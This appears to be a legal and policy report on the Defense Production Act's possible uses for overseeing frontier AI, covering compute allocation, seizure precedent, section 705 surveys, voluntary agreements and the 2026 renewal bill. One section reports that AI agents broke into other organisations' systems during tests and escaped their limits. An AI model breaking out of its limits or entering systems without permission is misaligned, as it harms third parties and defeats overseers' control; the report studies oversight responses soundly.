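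The Santa Barbara Independent's *Trump White House Trumps State of California in Fight over Sable Offshore* (2026) reported that Wilson also rejected California's argument that the administration had not asserted enough facts to justify using the Act. That would help a president who wanted to allocate compute. But Sable had asked for the order, because it wanted to pump oil and California would not let it. The case is therefore good evidence that a DPA order might help a willing company get past a state's objections to a data centre, but much weaker evidence that the government could take over an unwilling company's computers.

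### Hoarding and the masks of 2020

Section 102 prohibits accumulating a material the president has designated, either beyond reasonable needs or to resell it above the prevailing market price. The president must publish the designation in the Federal Register. A wilful violation carries the same penalty as disobeying a rated order.

President Trump used the section early in the pandemic, delegating its power to the Secretary of Health and Human Services on 23 March 2020. Two days later the department designated medical supplies that included N95 respirators, surgical masks, gloves and ventilators. On 30 March the FBI found a large stockpile during an operation against a Brooklyn man. The government announced that it would send about 192,000 N95 respirators, 598,000 gloves and other supplies to health workers in New York and New Jersey.

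Section 102, the hoarding law, forbids stockpiling but does not say that the government may take the goods, although people often describe this case as a seizure under that section. The health department said it had used the DPA to order the owner to hand over the goods and would pay him their pre-pandemic fair market value. The order probably depended on section 101, with the hoarding designation giving investigators a reason to look for the stockpile. The owner lost his expected profit but was entitled to payment.

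Prosecutors have had some success in court under section 102. Dodge and Tucker list *United States v. Topouzian* (2021), the prosecution of an Illinois medical supplier over masks, among the cases in which judges have upheld Title I powers.

Chips fit the Act's definition of materials, so the president could designate them by the same procedure. Section 102 would be easy to apply to a trader who filled a warehouse with H100s during a shortage and doubled the price. It would be much harder to apply to the companies that own most of the chips, because those companies use the chips they own. A developer with 200,000 chips in constant use can argue that all of them meet a reasonable business need, even if the government thinks no business should need so many.

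Harder cases fall in between. A company might buy chips a year before it has the electricity to run them, or to keep a competitor from getting them. Section 102 lets the president set conditions on how much is reasonable, so he could limit a company's stock to the chips it could power within, say, six months. He would have more difficulty limiting long-term rentals of cloud computing, because those are services and the section covers materials. But the 2020 list included sterilisation services, which gives officials some precedent for reading "materials" loosely.

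### The Steel Seizure case

Taking possession of a data centre would be a different kind of act from these. Under Title II of the original DPA, the government could seize property under strict conditions. An owner who disputed the price received 75% of the government's figure at once and could sue for the rest. Since Title II expired, a president has had to find another statute or rely on the Constitution alone. The main case on relying on the Constitution alone is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

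On 8 April 1952, hours before a national steel strike, President Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies' managers were to keep running them for the government. Truman argued that a stoppage would endanger troops in Korea and that his powers as chief executive and commander in chief allowed him to prevent it. On 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against him, six to three.

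At the time, Title II and the Selective Service Act both gave the president legal ways to seize property, but the government admitted that it had taken the property without meeting the conditions of either law. It described the DPA's procedure as too cumbersome for the crisis.

Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that a president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that this seizure had support in neither. Later courts have relied more on the concurring opinion of Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential acts into three categories:

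1. When Congress has authorised the act, expressly or by implication, the president's power is at its greatest.
2. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, he acts in a "zone of twilight" where the outcome may depend on events.
3. When he acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress, his power is at its "lowest ebb". He can rely only on powers the Constitution gives him, minus whatever powers Congress has over the matter.

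Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category because Congress had already passed laws on when the government could take private property, and Truman had not followed them. A rated order for computing time is in the first category if it stays within section 101. The Office of Legal Counsel relied on this category when it argued that the president could override California's laws.

If a president seized data centres without statutory authority, the seizure would fit the third category better than the second, because Congress let the general requisition power expire and kept narrower laws with their own conditions. He might claim that the second category applied because Congress had said nothing about computers. But if he ignored the narrower laws, he would be repeating Truman's mistake with less statutory support than Truman had. His argument would be strongest if an attack were already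 under way, when courts are most reluctant to interfere.

The ruling might still come too late to stop the government from training a model. The government held the steel mills for most of the 55 days between Truman's order and the Supreme Court's decision, because an appeals court suspended a judge's early order to return them. In 55 days, the 50,000 chips in the example would perform about 9.5 × 10^25 operations, enough to train a large model. A court could return the data centre to its owner and order the government to pay for its use, but undoing the training would be harder.

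### Laws that still allow possession

Several other statutes let the government take control of private plants or networks. None of them expires with the DPA.

| Law | When it applies | What the government may take | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 U.S.C. 3816, from the Selective Service Act of 1948 | A company refuses or fails to fill a compulsory order for articles or materials that Congress has authorised solely for the armed forces or the atomic energy programme | The company's plant, mine or other facility, to produce what the government requires | Fair and just compensation, including rent |
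| 47 U.S.C. 606(c), from the Communications Act of 1934 | The president proclaims war, a threat of war, a disaster or another national emergency | Radio stations and certain transmitting devices | Just compensation for use |
| 47 U.S.C. 606(d), from the same act | The president proclaims a state or threat of war involving the United States | Facilities for wire communication | Just compensation for use |

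Section 3816 is the closest surviving law to a requisition power, and it doesn't require a war. Before taking over a plant, the government must place an order, tell the company that it is using this law, and give the company a chance to comply. The law covers "articles or materials" and does not mention services. The government could use it against a factory that refused to make military chips, but other companies make Nvidia's chips, mostly in Taiwan, where American officials can't take over a plant.

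A data centre mainly sells the use of its machines, but the government could argue that a trained model is an "article" and that the data centre is a facility capable of producing it. That seems a stretch for a 1948 law aimed at factories and mines. Given *Youngstown*, a judge would probably want clearer statutory language before approving a takeover.

The Communications Act's definition of wire communication covers the fibre-optic cables that data centres depend on to connect to the outside world, but it doesn't naturally cover the chips inside them. The Act defines wire communication as the transmission of signals by wire or cable, including the equipment and services incidental to transmission, and the chips mostly process data.

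Section 606(d) may still offer a way to shut down a data centre. It lets the president close a wire communication facility as well as use one, so he could cut off a cluster that served customers over the internet. A training run inside a single building might continue, since it needs little outside contact once the data is in place. The power lasts until six months after the war or threat ends, unless Congress ends it sooner.

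Foreign owners have less protection. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president freeze foreign property during a declared emergency. He can take ownership only if the United States is engaged in armed hostilities or has been attacked, and only of property belonging to foreign countries, organisations or people he links to the hostilities or attack. The act would not help him take a data centre from an American company.

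### Using allocation to stop a training run

A president worried about a dangerous model would probably find it more useful to allocate computing power than to seize it, because he wouldn't need to run the data centre. The published arguments about stopping production concern oil, metals and meat, but they apply fairly directly to computing power.

The best historical evidence for a power to order a stop is the Senate report on the original bill, which Dodge and Tucker quote. It said the priority and allocation powers could be used to "stop or reduce the production of any item" and to forbid the use of a material for a particular purpose. It also mentioned restricting industries that "directly interfere with the national defense". The Commerce Department's rules on directives contain similar language. A government lawyer could cite both to argue that Congress meant allocation to include an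 order to stop.

In 1942 the War Production Board ordered most gold mines to shut so that miners and equipment could go to more essential work, acting under the wartime laws on which Congress later modelled the DPA. The owners sued for compensation, but in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) the Supreme Court ruled against them because the government had not occupied or used the mines. A company ordered to halt a training run might also be denied compensation.

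A company would have a better claim to compensation if the government gave the company's computing power to someone else. During the First World War, the government diverted the water that powered a paper mill at Niagara Falls so that other companies could make electricity for war work. In *International Paper Co. v. United States* (1931), the Supreme Court held that this was a taking and that the government owed the mill's owner compensation.

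Supporters of a broad power also cite the 2020 order on meat plants. Two federal district judges read it as requiring the plants to stay open, and one said Title I lets the president decide the "manner, conditions, and extent" of critical industries' operations. But two federal appeals courts, deciding where workers' claims against Tyson Foods should be heard, found that the company had not acted under federal direction. Baker also doubted that the order had compelled anything.

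The main argument against using allocation to stop a model is that allocating something normally means giving it to somebody. The Senate report described stopping production "in order to conserve the materials and manpower" that would otherwise go into an item, and the gold mine order stopped production for that purpose. An order to leave 100,000 chips idle because their owner was training a dangerous model would conserve nothing that defence needed. It would be safety regulation, and judges could readily invoke the major questions doctrine to ask whether Congress had authorised it.

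The president could reply that the Act's definition of "national defense" includes protecting critical infrastructure. If a model could help attackers shut down the power grid, he might say, stopping its training would promote the national defense whether or not anyone else used the chips. The line in the Senate report about industries that interfere with defense supports him. But the report is not part of the statute, and Commerce's rules allow allocation only for a shortage or a severe disruption of supply. He would have to change those rules first or defend an order that broke them.

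The legality of a halt would depend largely on how the government used the chips. A directive that moved them to an urgent military project would have a sound basis in section 101 if rated orders could not meet the need, and it would stop the commercial run as a side effect. If the government had no real use for them, a court would probably block the order, unless it accepted the Office of Legal Counsel's view that courts cannot question the president's judgment of necessity. Even on that view, a judge would decide what "allocate" means, as *Loper Bright* requires.

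A set-aside could slow a training run with less legal risk. If Commerce reserved 30% of a cluster for expected military orders, a 100-day run would take about 143 days on the remaining chips. Commerce would have to impose similar burdens on other suppliers, so it could not easily single out one developer. A company might also move the work to a data centre abroad. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, so the company could resume from the last copy when the order expired.

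## Federal AI oversight after the 2023 order, and how much of it rests on the Act

Very little of what the federal government now asks of frontier developers rests on the Defense Production Act. President Trump set up the current system in Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June 2026, more than sixteen months after he revoked President Biden's order. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, cites "the Constitution and the laws of the United States of America" as its authority and does not mention the DPA. Trump did not need the Act because he invited companies to cooperate, which a president can do without a statute, whereas Biden was compelling them to report.

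### The voluntary testing framework

The order gave agencies until 1 August to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency, the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a framework that let developers ask whether a model they were building would be covered. A developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", and help choose those partners.

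This framework covers fewer subjects than the 2023 duty but gives officials a closer look at the model. Biden's order made companies describe their training plans, security and test results, but did not provide for government testers to check them. Trump's order lets officials examine the model, though mainly for cyber abilities, and does not mention biological weapons. It also replaces the compute threshold with a test of what a model can do, so a developer that gets better results from less training compute, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, would no longer escape attention for that reason. But the government gets access only when a model is nearly ready for use, whereas the 2023 duty covered training runs that companies were still planning.

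Trump had planned to sign a broader order in May but postponed the ceremony, reportedly after several technology executives objected (SiliconANGLE, *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order*, 2026). The Congressional Research Service warned that the voluntary version could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part or if 30 days was too short to find a model's dangers.

By mid-October the administration still had not published the framework. Conner (2026) noted in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* that this left open which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

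The words "de facto" in Conner's title matter because section 3(c) of the order rules out reading that section as authority for mandatory licensing or approval of new models. But section 5 leaves agencies' other legal powers intact, and a developer has to consider how officials might use them. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, but does not give the legal basis. The Pentagon had already blacklisted the company. The order sets no penalty for refusing a voluntary review, but a developer could reasonably conclude that refusing would be risky, so "de facto licensing" may fairly describe the pressure on companies.

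On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a second voluntary arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. AP reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. According to NDTV Profit, the companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and Trump called the accord "morally binding". It is not legally binding, so a company that dropped its auditor would be embarrassed and might anger the president, but it could not be prosecuted under the accord.

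### Section 705 surveys in 2026

The Commerce Department still uses section 705, the legal basis of the 2023 duty, to survey other industries. The Pentagon and Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security began surveying about 500 additive manufacturing (3D printing) companies on 16 November 2026, according to a Pentagon release carried in Newsroom America's *Pentagon and Commerce Launch National Survey to Tear Down Additive Manufacturing Barriers* (2026).

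The military wants to print spare parts where it needs them, including parts that nobody makes any more. Before it can rely on a printed part, someone has to test the raw material, the machine's calibration, the software and the finished shape together. This process, called qualification, can take years and is especially hard on small companies. Officials want to know why it is so slow and expensive.

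| | 3D printing survey, November 2026 | AI reporting duty, 2023 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To make printed parts cheaper and quicker to qualify for military use | To learn what frontier models could do, how companies protected them, and whether defence companies could rely on them |
| Respondents | About 500 manufacturers, suppliers of printers and materials, and service providers | Developers chosen by the Bureau; the proposed rule would have covered at most about 15 companies |
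| Questions | Capital spending, use of machines, supplies of powder and other materials, software | Training plans, protection of model weights, red-team results, computing clusters |
| Frequency | A single survey | A single survey in January 2024, then quarterly reports under the proposed rule |

The new 3D printing survey is much closer than the 2023 AI duty to the industry studies that Congress explicitly approved in 2003. Its questions concern production, and officials plan to use the answers to set common standards and choose investments. Part of the AI duty is similar, since asking a developer how it tests a model that a defence company might use is not very different from asking a company how it proves that a printed part is safe for an aircraft. But the AI duty was most exposed to legal challenge over its questions about biological weapons, which have no counterpart in the 3D printing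 survey.

The Commerce Department could probably survey frontier AI developers today if it kept to subjects such as chip supply, security and reliability in military use. The Bureau of Industry and Security's page for another survey reproduces the rules, which require a company that receives a survey to answer fully by the deadline, even if it has a confidentiality agreement with a customer. The Bureau may exempt a company that is less than a year old or has no physical presence in the United States.

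Companies may also have commercial reasons to answer. *The Pentagon and Commerce Department Solicit AM Data Nationwide*, an article on the trade site 3DPrint.com, predicted that most companies asked for data would cooperate because they depend on Pentagon business, though some might worry about how Commerce protects American technology from China. The largest AI developers earn most of their money from other customers, so the legal duty to answer would probably matter more to them.

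The 2023 duty was also small by the standards of these surveys. A Federal Register notice estimated that the Bureau's whole survey programme would take 28,000 respondents 8 to 14 hours each, or 308,000 hours a year in total. At that rate, the 500 companies in the 3D printing survey would spend 4,000 to 7,000 hours in total. Commerce expected its AI rule to take 5,000 hours a year, though far fewer companies would have shared the work.

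Section 705 also supports at least one continuing duty. A February 2026 notice in the Federal Register links it to a rule requiring companies to keep records of transactions under the priorities system for at least three years. This weakens the argument that Biden's reporting duty was unusual simply because it was ongoing. But keeping records until officials ask for them is a lighter obligation than sending the government a report every quarter.

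### How a voluntary agreement works

Section 708, the DPA's provision on voluntary agreements, gives competitors an antitrust defence when they cooperate at the government's request. They get it only by following a set procedure:

1. The president finds that circumstances may directly threaten national defence or the programmes that prepare for it.
2. He can delegate the job of sponsoring an agreement to an official whom the Senate has confirmed. The official must consult the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission at least ten days ahead, according to Justia's *2010 US Code* (2010), and needs the Attorney General's approval.
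3. The sponsor sends a proposal to the Attorney General and the Federal Emergency Management Agency. That agency's rules, in the government's online eCFR, require the proposal to explain the agreement's purpose and the facts behind the president's finding.
4. The sponsor and the companies work out the terms. Before they take effect, the sponsor must certify that the agreement is necessary, and the Attorney General must find in writing that no less anticompetitive arrangement would reasonably achieve its purpose.
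5. The companies carry out the agreement through "plans of action", which are written methods for putting it into practice.

A company later sued or prosecuted under antitrust law can then use the agreement as a defence. Under section 708, the company must prove that it followed the rules and stayed within the agreement's terms, and it loses the defence if it acted for the purpose of violating antitrust law. The protection is narrower than a general exemption and would not cover, for example, a private conversation about prices after an approved meeting on supplies.

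Trump began this process for weapons makers on 11 June 2026. In a memorandum in the Federal Register (2026), he found that limited capacity, fragile supply chains and other bottlenecks might impair the country's ability to produce munitions. He authorized the Secretary of Defense to arrange agreements, subject to the required consultation and approval.

The memorandum followed heavy use of missiles in the war with Iran. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing as Iran war intensifies concerns* cited an April analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that found the United States might have used more than half its stock of four critical munitions. The memorandum covered only the first step and the delegation in the second, so companies still had no approved agreement to rely on. It also did not order any company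 to make anything.

Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official responsible for industrial policy, said he had worked for nine months on a plan to bring all the makers of solid rocket motors into one room. He wanted to do this because 10 to 12 companies now hoped to enter a market that had long had too few suppliers. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential ‘collusion’ through Defense Production Act* (2026), he said the aim was to let suppliers "communicate and work together, essentially collude".

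That frank description helps explain why the Attorney General has a role. A group of suppliers deciding how to approach a market could fix a shortage, but it could also keep out newcomers or raise the Pentagon's costs. The president's finding is a weak safeguard because he need only decide that a threat may exist. The Attorney General's review is stronger, although the Attorney General also works for the president.

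The power to make these agreements does not expire with the rest of the Act, so the Pentagon could continue its munitions talks during a lapse. In 2009 Congress extended the time limit on each agreement from two years to five, according to amendment notes on the trade law site CustomsMobile. Officials can renew an agreement when it runs out.

### What the Act could add after the summer's break-ins

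In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms on secret safety measures* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the White House worked with companies on safety measures it kept secret, and that members of Congress attacked its approach as "ad-hoc". Sections 705 and 708 of the Act could each give a clearer legal basis to different parts of this work.

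Commerce could use section 705 to ask every major developer which systems its agents had entered, how those agents had escaped their limits, and what the company had changed since. The connection to the DPA would be close if the victims included defence suppliers or operators of critical infrastructure, but looser if an agent had broken into an ordinary website. In that case, critics could again object that officials were using a law about production to regulate safety.

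The Bureau's own rules also bar it from requesting data that duplicates "adequate and authoritative data" already available to it from a federal source. If a developer had already reported an incident to another agency under the voluntary framework, and that agency could share the details, the developer might argue that the Bureau had no reason to ask. The argument would fail if the earlier report were incomplete. An incident survey would also tell officials about a break-in only after it happened.

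Section 708 would be more useful if developers wanted to act together. Sharing a warning about a software flaw is unlikely to break antitrust law, but an agreement among the leading companies to delay training more capable models would be much riskier, because competitors would be agreeing to limit what they produce. Trump's 2026 order does not give companies an antitrust defence for such a delay, but a voluntary agreement approved under Section 708 could.

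The wording of section 708 now leaves room for an agreement to slow production. Before 2009, the section's purposes included expanding "productive capacity and supply beyond levels needed to meet essential civilian demand", which would have been a poor basis for a slowdown. Congress replaced that passage with "national defense". An opponent could still cite the section's heading in the U.S. Code, which refers to the "expansion of production capacity and supply", to argue that Congress never intended to protect a slowdown. But the operative text is broader than the heading, so the government probably has the better argument if it can connect the delay to a specific threat, such as AI attacks on the power grid.

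There are also good policy objections to such an agreement. The companies with the most advanced models would gain if smaller rivals agreed to stop catching up, so the Attorney General would have to consider whether shared safety tests could achieve the same purpose with less harm to competition. A developer could also refuse to join, or leave later, and carry on training. An agreement would be most useful where each company wanted to slow down but feared losing ground by doing so alone.

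### Compulsion, cooperation and a dedicated statute

Congress could instead pass a law written for AI. The three approaches differ on four main points:

| | Duty under section 705 | Voluntary framework or accord | Dedicated AI statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceability | Subpoena, court order, or prosecution for wilful refusal | No legal penalty for refusing | Penalties chosen by Congress, possibly including a power to block a release |
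| Secrecy | Companies' answers are normally confidential | The terms may be secret as well | Congress decides what becomes public |
| Durability | The president can end the duty, and the power is subject to the sunset clause | The president or the companies can withdraw | Lasts until Congress changes it, unless it has its own expiry date |
| Vote in Congress | Not needed to create the duty, but needed to renew most of the Act | Not needed | Needed at the start |

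Section 705 is the strongest existing option for getting information from an unwilling company, but officials cannot use it to make a developer fix a dangerous model or delay its release. If the developer agrees, the voluntary framework can give officials access to the model itself, and they may learn more from it than from a written report. The government can also put pressure on a reluctant developer through federal contracts, but that pressure depends on how much the company values the government's business and how the president feels about the company, so it is a poor way to treat all developers alike.

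Neither existing approach tells the public much about particular models. Commerce published its proposed AI rule in 2024 and invited comments, so outsiders could see and object to what it planned to ask, though they would never have seen the answers. Under the 2026 framework, the agencies have withheld the rules as well. Secrecy doesn't fully protect the companies. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target for attackers, and Representative Nancy Mace gave a similar warning about the 2023 reports.

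A statute could make public the information people need, such as test methods, while keeping confidential the security details that would help an attacker. Congress has several drafts to work from. The Congressional Research Service lists the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, which would require evaluations of certain models before release, and a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, which covers transparency and security testing of frontier models. The law firm Pillsbury describes a bipartisan draft from around the time of Trump's order, possibly the same one, that would also temporarily override some state AI laws.

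That last provision shows one drawback of waiting for a federal statute. States such as California and New York have already passed laws on frontier models, and developers may support a federal law partly because it would replace the state laws. A weak federal statute that overrode stronger state rules could leave the public less protected.

A lapse of the DPA would not end the voluntary framework, because Trump did not base it on the Act. But he or a later president could end it. A statute would be harder to undo, which is its main advantage but also a risk in a field that changes so quickly. If Congress had written the 10^26 threshold into law in 2023, changing it would have required another law. Biden's order let Commerce adjust the number without a vote.

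The votes for a new statute may be hard to find. Democrats won both chambers on 3 November 2026 and take control on 3 January 2027, according to *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. By 12 November they had won at least 255 House seats and, with allied independents, at least 55 Senate seats. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Democrats would therefore need substantial Republican support to impose a reporting duty that Trump opposed. They would have more influence over section 705 and the other expiring powers, because a president who wants to keep those powers needs Congress to renew them.

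## The 2026 renewal: the reform bill and the deadline of 11 December

The DPA Modernization Act of 2026 (H.R. 7688) is the one detailed proposal in Congress to change the Defense Production Act's expiring powers as well as extend them. It would renew the powers until 30 September 2031 and amend all three of the law's surviving titles. Representative Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, introduced the bill with two other Republicans and two Democrats on 25 February 2026, the day after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic.

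The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 on 4 March, eight days after Hegseth's threat, which members argued about at the same meeting. The Congressional Research Service dates the vote to 15 April, but the bill history in wtfvote.us' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) shows that the committee voted on 4 March and filed its report on 15 April.

These are the changes that would matter most to an AI company:

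| Subject | Current law | H.R. 7688 |
|---|---|---|
| Rated orders and allocation, section 101(a) | What the president deems "necessary or appropriate" | What the president deems "necessary" |
| Control of the civilian market, section 101(b) | Findings of scarcity and hardship | The same findings, plus a declared emergency or disaster, and a time limit |
| Demands for information, section 705 | "Necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" | "Necessary", with no sensitive personal data |
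| Maximum fines, sections 103 and 705 | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Lawsuits against uses of the Act | Various courts | Only the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit |

### The emergency condition

The most prominent change concerns declared emergencies. The reported text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), lists three kinds: a national emergency declared by the president, a natural disaster he has declared under the Stafford Act, and a public health emergency the health secretary has determined to exist.

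Representative Sam Liccardo thought this condition would cover all of Title I. In his speech to the committee, published in his office's *Rep. Sam Liccardo Forces Vote on Pentagon’s Misguided AI Posture* (2026), he praised it for "narrowing the scope of Title I authorities to declared national emergencies". The Congressional Research Service reads the condition the same way.

The bill's text is narrower than that, because it puts the condition in section 101(b), which restricts only the president's control over "the general distribution of any material in the civilian market". The bill adds no such condition to section 101(a), which creates the powers to place rated orders and allocate supplies. It also keeps the instruction in section 101(d) that agencies write rules for using those powers in both emergencies and non-emergencies, which would make little sense if every use required an emergency.

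The broad reading would also require each new rated contract or order to have a link to an emergency, even in ordinary defence contracting. Agencies place hundreds of thousands of rated contracts and orders a year. A committee that wanted such a large change would probably have written it into section 101(a).

Even on the broad reading, a president would seldom have trouble finding an emergency. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 does not define "emergency", and a president can renew one every year by notifying Congress. In recent years, more than 40 have been in force at once, many of them as a basis for sanctions. The oldest, over Iran, dates from 1979. Congress can pass a resolution to end an emergency, but the president can veto it.

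The government would find it harder to meet the bill's requirement that it use the powers "to address" the emergency. An old emergency over a foreign government's conduct would not justify an unrelated order to an American software company, at least if a court were willing to examine the connection.

The condition would not have stopped Hegseth in February. A rated order for Claude does not control how a material circulates among civilians, so he would have needed to name a national emergency only if the broad reading is right. He could then have cited the emergency over malicious cyber activity, which President Biden used for his 2023 cloud rules, and argued that the government needed priority access to Claude to defend its networks. But that would have been a poor reason for removing Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, so the company would have gained a useful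 extra argument.

The condition would matter more for chips. To decide which civilian buyers across the country could have advanced chips, a president would need a declared emergency as well as the existing findings. He would also have to stop after a year, unless he personally reported to Congress that national defence required up to 180 days more. But section 101(b) covers only materials, and renting time on a cloud company's chips is a service, so a president could try to avoid both limits by allocating computing time instead of chips.

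### The word "appropriate"

The bill would delete the words "or appropriate" from section 101(a), as House Democrats had proposed in their 2025 draft. The change could have helped Anthropic, because Hegseth's remark about the Pentagon's many other vendors and President Trump's "We don't need it" are harder to reconcile with an order that must be "necessary" than with one that need only be "appropriate".

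The president would still decide what he "deems" necessary, though. The Office of Legal Counsel has argued that courts probably cannot review that judgment, and the bill does not address this argument. Judges also sometimes read "necessary" to mean little more than useful. The deletion would strengthen a company's case but would not give it a reliable defence.

The change would have a larger effect on section 705, the basis of the 2023 reporting duty, because the bill also removes the president's "discretion" there. The deleted words would have helped the Commerce Department most in court after *Loper Bright*. The bill also narrows the sentence on industry studies, replacing information the government wants "in order to perform" a study with information "essential to perform" it. The Congressional Research Service's account of the changes to section 705 lists the higher fines and the bar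 on personal data but not this tighter wording.

If a later president revived the 2023 reporting duty under the amended section, Commerce could still make a good case for asking which developers had enough computing power to supply the military. Commerce would have more difficulty justifying quarterly reports from every large developer, or a general request for "other information" about safety, because it would have to show why it could not do its work without the answers.

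But another part of the bill would make some safety questions easier to defend by adding "public health emergency preparedness and response activities" to the definition of "national defense". Tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon were among the weakest parts of Commerce's case in 2024. Under the new definition, officials could say they needed the results to prepare for an epidemic.

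If Congress passed the bill, this would be the fifth major addition to the definition since 1980, and the fourth made by a law that also renewed the Act. The bill would widen the purposes for which a president could use the Act's powers but narrow the wording of those powers.

### Penalties, personal data and courts

The bill would raise the maximum fine tenfold, to $100,000, which would change little for a large AI developer. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement, for example, could have been worth $200 million, or 2,000 times as much. The bill would not change the prison terms, which are the more serious threat. The tenfold increase would also apply to fines for officials who wrongly disclose what companies tell them under section 705.

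The bar on personal data covers information about individuals that could cause "substantial harm, embarrassment, inconvenience, or unfairness" if exposed. It would stop officials from using section 705 to demand users' private conversations with a chatbot. It would not affect questions about training runs, the security of model weights or most test results, because a developer can answer those without naming anyone. It also would not stop the government from buying commercial data on Americans and analysing it with AI, a practice Amodei feared.

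Sending every challenge to the D.C. Circuit would have mattered a great deal to Anthropic, which lost there over one supply chain designation after winning in San Francisco over the other. The bill would not have moved the San Francisco case, because the government made that designation under a different law, but a lawsuit against a DPA order would have had to start in the D.C. Circuit. Appeals courts normally decide cases on a written record, without a trial, so a company would also have had less opportunity to establish facts such as whether a restriction is part of its model or only part of its contract.

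The rule would give companies and agencies a single national answer sooner. State and federal judges in California have already disagreed about the order to restart Sable Offshore's pipeline. But the rule would also give one court great influence over a law that judges have rarely interpreted.

### What the bill says about AI

H.R. 7688 mentions artificial intelligence once, in a provision that would create a Subcommittee on Emerging Technology within the Defense Production Act Committee. The subcommittee would choose which technologies to cover. It would have to consider AI and robotics, biotechnology, quantum computing, semiconductors and others, but could leave any of them out.

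The subcommittee would study how these technologies affect or might benefit national defence, and how industry and agencies could use them. Only the findings on use, such as ways to save resources and fill gaps in supply, would have to appear in the committee's annual report to Congress. The bill does not direct the subcommittee to examine the dangers of frontier models or the terms on which the military buys them.

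A software rule is more relevant to the Anthropic dispute. Agencies buying software with money appropriated under the Act would have to choose a commercially available off-the-shelf product unless none meets their requirements or is practicable to buy. Anthropic could cite this as a sign that Congress prefers standard products to ones the government has made a company alter. But the Pentagon could answer that a model with Anthropic's restrictions did not meet its requirements. The rule also would not apply to a contract paid for with other money.

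Another provision could make it harder for a supplier to refuse an order. It would let the head of an agency with Title I powers "waive or revise relevant regulations" to speed up purchases of critical technologies. A company's grounds for refusing a rated order are in regulations, not in the Act itself. The Congressional Research Service notes that the bill does not define which regulations are "relevant".

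The bill takes its definition of critical technologies from the DPA's section on foreign investment. That definition covers military goods and technologies under various export controls. A frontier model would not automatically qualify, but the government could probably bring one within the definition by putting it under export control. Commerce can already set aside its own grounds for refusal, but a court would find it harder to object if Congress had expressly authorised a waiver for this kind of purchase.

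The bill does not specify whether a rated order can override a company's terms of use or make it retrain a model. It does not set a compute threshold for reporting or require any company to test a model. It also keeps section 705's extra two years, so on Neenan and Nicastro's reading the information power would last until September 2033.

The bill would require agencies to tell Congress more about how they use the Act. Each agency with delegated powers under Title I or III would have to submit an annual strategy with a full list of its priority ratings, allocations and financing, and of any voluntary agreements that support the strategy. The Hudson Institute found that no such list exists. The director of the Office of Management and Budget would have to testify to the House and Senate banking committees within 90 days of the annual report of the Defense Production Act Committee, which the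 director would also run.

A rated order for Claude would have appeared in the Pentagon's list, but Hegseth's threat would not have, because he never placed an order. The bill also does not require agencies to list their demands for information under section 705, so a future president could survey AI companies without the survey appearing in the report.

### The failed amendment

Liccardo proposed a more specific amendment, which would have barred agencies from retaliating against companies that put safety limits on "high-risk technologies" (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Silicon Valley Legislator Previews Congressional Action in Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute*, 2026). Two days before the committee met, Axios' *Dems tee up legislative response to Pentagon AI fight* (2026) reported that Democrats in both chambers were preparing responses to the Anthropic dispute and that Liccardo would use the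 DPA bill for his. He told the committee that the Pentagon had every right to ignore Anthropic's warnings or buy from another company, but not to punish Anthropic for those warnings.

The committee rejected the amendment 16–25, and Nextgov reported that support split along party lines. Davidson called it "out of place" in a normally bipartisan bill and said Congress had not yet worked out what to do about AI. The committee's chairman, French Hill of Arkansas, worried about "undercutting all government authority" and said the Act "should be trying to manage scarcity".

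Hill meant this as a reason to keep Liccardo's proposal out of the bill, but it is an equally good reason not to use Title I against Anthropic. In February the Pentagon wanted different terms for an AI model it already had, and it faced no shortage of models. A lawyer for an AI company could quote Hill in court, though one chairman's remark would carry little weight against the wording of section 101.

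The 16 members who lost on the amendment evidently went on to support the bill, since the two votes together account for all 41 members who approved it. This suggests Democrats on the committee cared more about renewing and reforming the Act than about using it to settle the Anthropic dispute. Davidson and Hill said they wanted to keep working with Democrats on AI policy, but the reported text contains no version of Liccardo's proposal.

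### Energy projects and equity stakes

Complaints about energy and government shareholdings shaped the bill more visibly than the arguments over AI did. The Congressional Research Service's account of the bill's background covers the pandemic, Ukraine, clean energy and minerals, but not the 2023 reporting duty or the threat to Anthropic. On 17 March, House members also discussed the Sable pipeline order, according to an index in the Congressional Record's *Defense Production Act*.

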